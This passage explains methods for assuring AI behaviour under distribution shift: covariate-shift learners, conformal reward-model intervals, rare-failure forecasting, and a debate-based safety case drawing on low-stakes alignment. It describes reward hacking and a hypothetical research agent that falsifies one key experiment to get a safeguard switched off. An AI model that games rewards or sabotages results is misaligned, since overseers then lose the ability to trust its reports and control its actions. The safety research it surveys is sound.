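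Suppose a straight line through the origin divides points in a plane into two classes, and the training examples determine the line's direction to within 0.01 radians. All the lines in this range agree except in thin wedges, which contain about 0.6% of the training distribution if the points are normally distributed around the origin. The learner counts how many new inputs fall in the wedges. If 1% do, any line in the range has an error of about 1% or less on the new distribution. If 30% do, the learner refuses. Counting inputs in the wedges is a more relevant check than measuring the general distance between the two distributions, because the wedges can contain 30% of the new inputs even when the distributions look similar in other respects.

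The wedges are harder to handle in higher dimensions. Klivans and colleagues use statistics such as the averages of products of coordinates to check that the new inputs don't concentrate in the wedges. They give efficient algorithms for several simple classes, including decision trees, when the training inputs follow a normal or uniform distribution.

Many early algorithms of this kind refused after even a tiny shift. In *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024) give versions that tolerate moderate shifts, again for simple classes and standard training distributions. No comparable result exists for the neural networks that developers deploy. The guarantee also covers only average error over the new distribution, so it supports a claim about a new use but not about every input.

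### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction estimates a quantity with an interval instead of a single number. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply it to reward models in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. They train the model to predict a range of possible rewards for each response. They then use a separate calibration set of responses with known rewards, and choose the intervals so that at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of them contain the known reward. If a new response is exchangeable with the calibration set, meaning that the order of the responses carries no information, its interval contains the true reward with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

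The probability is an average over responses. In the first section's table of five responses, intervals that always missed the reward of $y_4$ but contained the other four rewards would have 99.99% coverage on samples from $D$. Reward modelling needs intervals that are reliable for each individual response. Pan and colleagues prove a guarantee of that kind, but it holds only in the limit of a large calibration set. It also requires the calibration and test responses to be independent draws from one distribution, and the predicted ranges to converge to the true ones.

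The assumption of a single distribution fails once the policy moves away from the reward model's data, which is where intervals would be most useful. Pan and colleagues use the width of an interval to decide how much weight each response gets in GRPO, which compares the scores of several responses to the same prompt. In one of their examples, a user asks for a brief tip, and the reward model gives 8 points to a good answer and 20 to a long one full of buzzwords. The group's average is 9, so GRPO makes the good answer less likely. A wide interval around the score of 20 would reduce the long answer's influence. In experiments on three preference datasets, their method reduced reward hacking, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the interval will be wide when the reward model is wrong.

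If no response is more than $C_\infty$ times as likely in deployment as in the calibration set, the bound on the chance that an interval misses the true reward rises from $\alpha$ to $C_\infty\,\alpha$. To keep that chance to at most 1% with $C_\infty = 50$, a developer needs $\alpha = 0.0002$, and the calibration set must contain at least 4,999 responses for the intervals to be finite.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) restores the full guarantee by weighting each calibration example by its density ratio. In RLHF, developers can compute this ratio if the prompts stay the same and the calibration responses come from the reference model. But the method gives an infinite interval to any response that is much likelier under the new policy than under the reference model. With 10,000 calibration responses whose weights average 1 and $\alpha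 = 0.1$, this happens when the response is more than about 1,100 times likelier. An infinite interval is correct but useless for scoring, so in practice these responses go unscored.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Evaluators can sometimes learn about failures that never appear in their tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that a model would give a harmful response to each test query, even if it doesn't give one when asked once. They calculate this probability from the model's token probabilities if the harmful text is fixed, or from repeated samples if it isn't. The largest probability among the queries tends to grow in a regular way with the number of queries, so they extrapolate it from a small test to a large deployment.

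The extrapolation uses the transformed probability $-\log(-\log p)$, which in the extreme tail grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of queries. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of $10^{-9}$ of producing a harmful response, and the worst of 10,000 has a probability of $10^{-6}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the method predicts that it will shrink by another third with each further hundredfold increase in queries. The worst of a million queries would then have a probability of about $10^{-4}$, and the worst of 100 million about 0.002.

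Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict harmful behaviour across up to three orders of magnitude more queries than they had tested. The method assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as deployment queries, and that the tail continues smoothly. If a phrase always triggers a failure but occurs only once in 10 million queries, the other queries may contain no sign of it. In the work of Hamidieh and colleagues, a small calibration set misses the rare exploit for the same reason.

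Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested ways to estimate the probability of a rare output, such as a failure, without waiting for it to occur. They used small transformers, artificial input distributions, and outputs with probabilities between about one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Their most successful methods use importance sampling, which searches for inputs that lead to the rare output, samples similar inputs more often, and corrects for the oversampling with the density ratio.

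Suppose a failure has probability one in a million under $D$, and the search finds a distribution in which the failing inputs are 1,000 times more common. Among 10,000 samples from this distribution, about ten fail. Each counts for $1/1000$ of a failure, which gives the right estimate of $10/(10{,}000 \times 1{,}000)$, or one in a million. Sampling directly from $D$ would take about 10 million inputs to produce ten failures.

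If the search never finds the failing inputs, however, the estimate is too low. Wu and Hilton also tried fitting a distribution to the numbers from which the model computes its next token, and extrapolating into the tail. This worked better than random sampling but less well than importance sampling. Both approaches need an input distribution that a computer can sample from, so they don't remove the problem of predicting what users will do. They can support a claim of a much lower failure rate on a known distribution, which leaves room for a larger density ratio between that distribution and deployment.

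### When no single decision is costly

Paul Christiano argued in *Low-stakes alignment* (2021) that good average performance is enough when a small number of decisions can't cause much harm. Developers can then keep training on the inputs the system receives in use, so that, as in DAgger, the average error is taken over those inputs. If the inputs change, the system makes some mistakes, the developers collect new data, and performance recovers before the losses become large.

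A simplified learner shows why no limit on the shift is necessary. Suppose one of a million candidate rules is always correct. The system follows the majority of the rules that remain, and after every 1,000 decisions the developers discard all the rules that were wrong. If the system makes a mistake, at least half of the remaining rules made it too, so the developers discard at least half of them at the next update. This can happen at most 19 times, with at most 1,000 mistakes before each update, so the system makes at most 19,000 mistakes, or 0.19% of 10 million decisions, even if an adversary chooses every input.

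If each mistake costs a dollar, the total loss is at most 19,000 dollars, an average of about a fifth of a cent per decision. If one mistake can cost a billion dollars, the bound doesn't rule out that loss, because the mistake may come before the first update. Faster retraining reduces the number of mistakes but can't undo one. The argument also requires someone to notice the mistakes. For neural networks, there is no comparable theoretical limit on the number of mistakes before recovery.

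Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) use Christiano's argument in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The developers train it through debate, in which AI systems argue about an answer and point out each other's errors to help a human judge. The case rests on four claims:

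1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at this game is mostly honest.
3. It will not become much less honest during deployment, because training continues.
4. The deployment can tolerate some errors.

The fourth claim is necessary because the second includes the word "mostly". Training can support a low average rate of dishonest answers, and continued training can extend it to new research questions, but neither shows that the agent will be honest about a particular question. Suppose that it is dishonest in 1% of 1,000 experiments. The ten false results may do little damage if the researchers repeat every important experiment and combine many results. But if the company relies on one experiment to decide whether to switch off a safeguard, a single false result may be enough to cause harm, and an agent that wanted to cause harm would choose to falsify that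 result.

Buhl and colleagues present the case as a sketch with open problems. For instance, the training must explore enough of the agent's possible behaviour that the agent can't hold back a dishonest strategy for later. Debate itself addresses the difficulty of noticing mistakes, which grows as the agent's work becomes too complicated for people to check directly.

The low-stakes condition applies the uniform requirement to the harm caused by the system's mistakes instead of to its accuracy, as the recoverability constant does for imitation. No decision, however rare, may cause more harm than the developers can accept. They can reduce this harm by restricting permissions, keeping backups and requiring a person to approve irreversible actions. These measures are easier to inspect than a neural network, but someone still has to check that they cover every way the system can act, including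 through network connections that are supposed to be closed.
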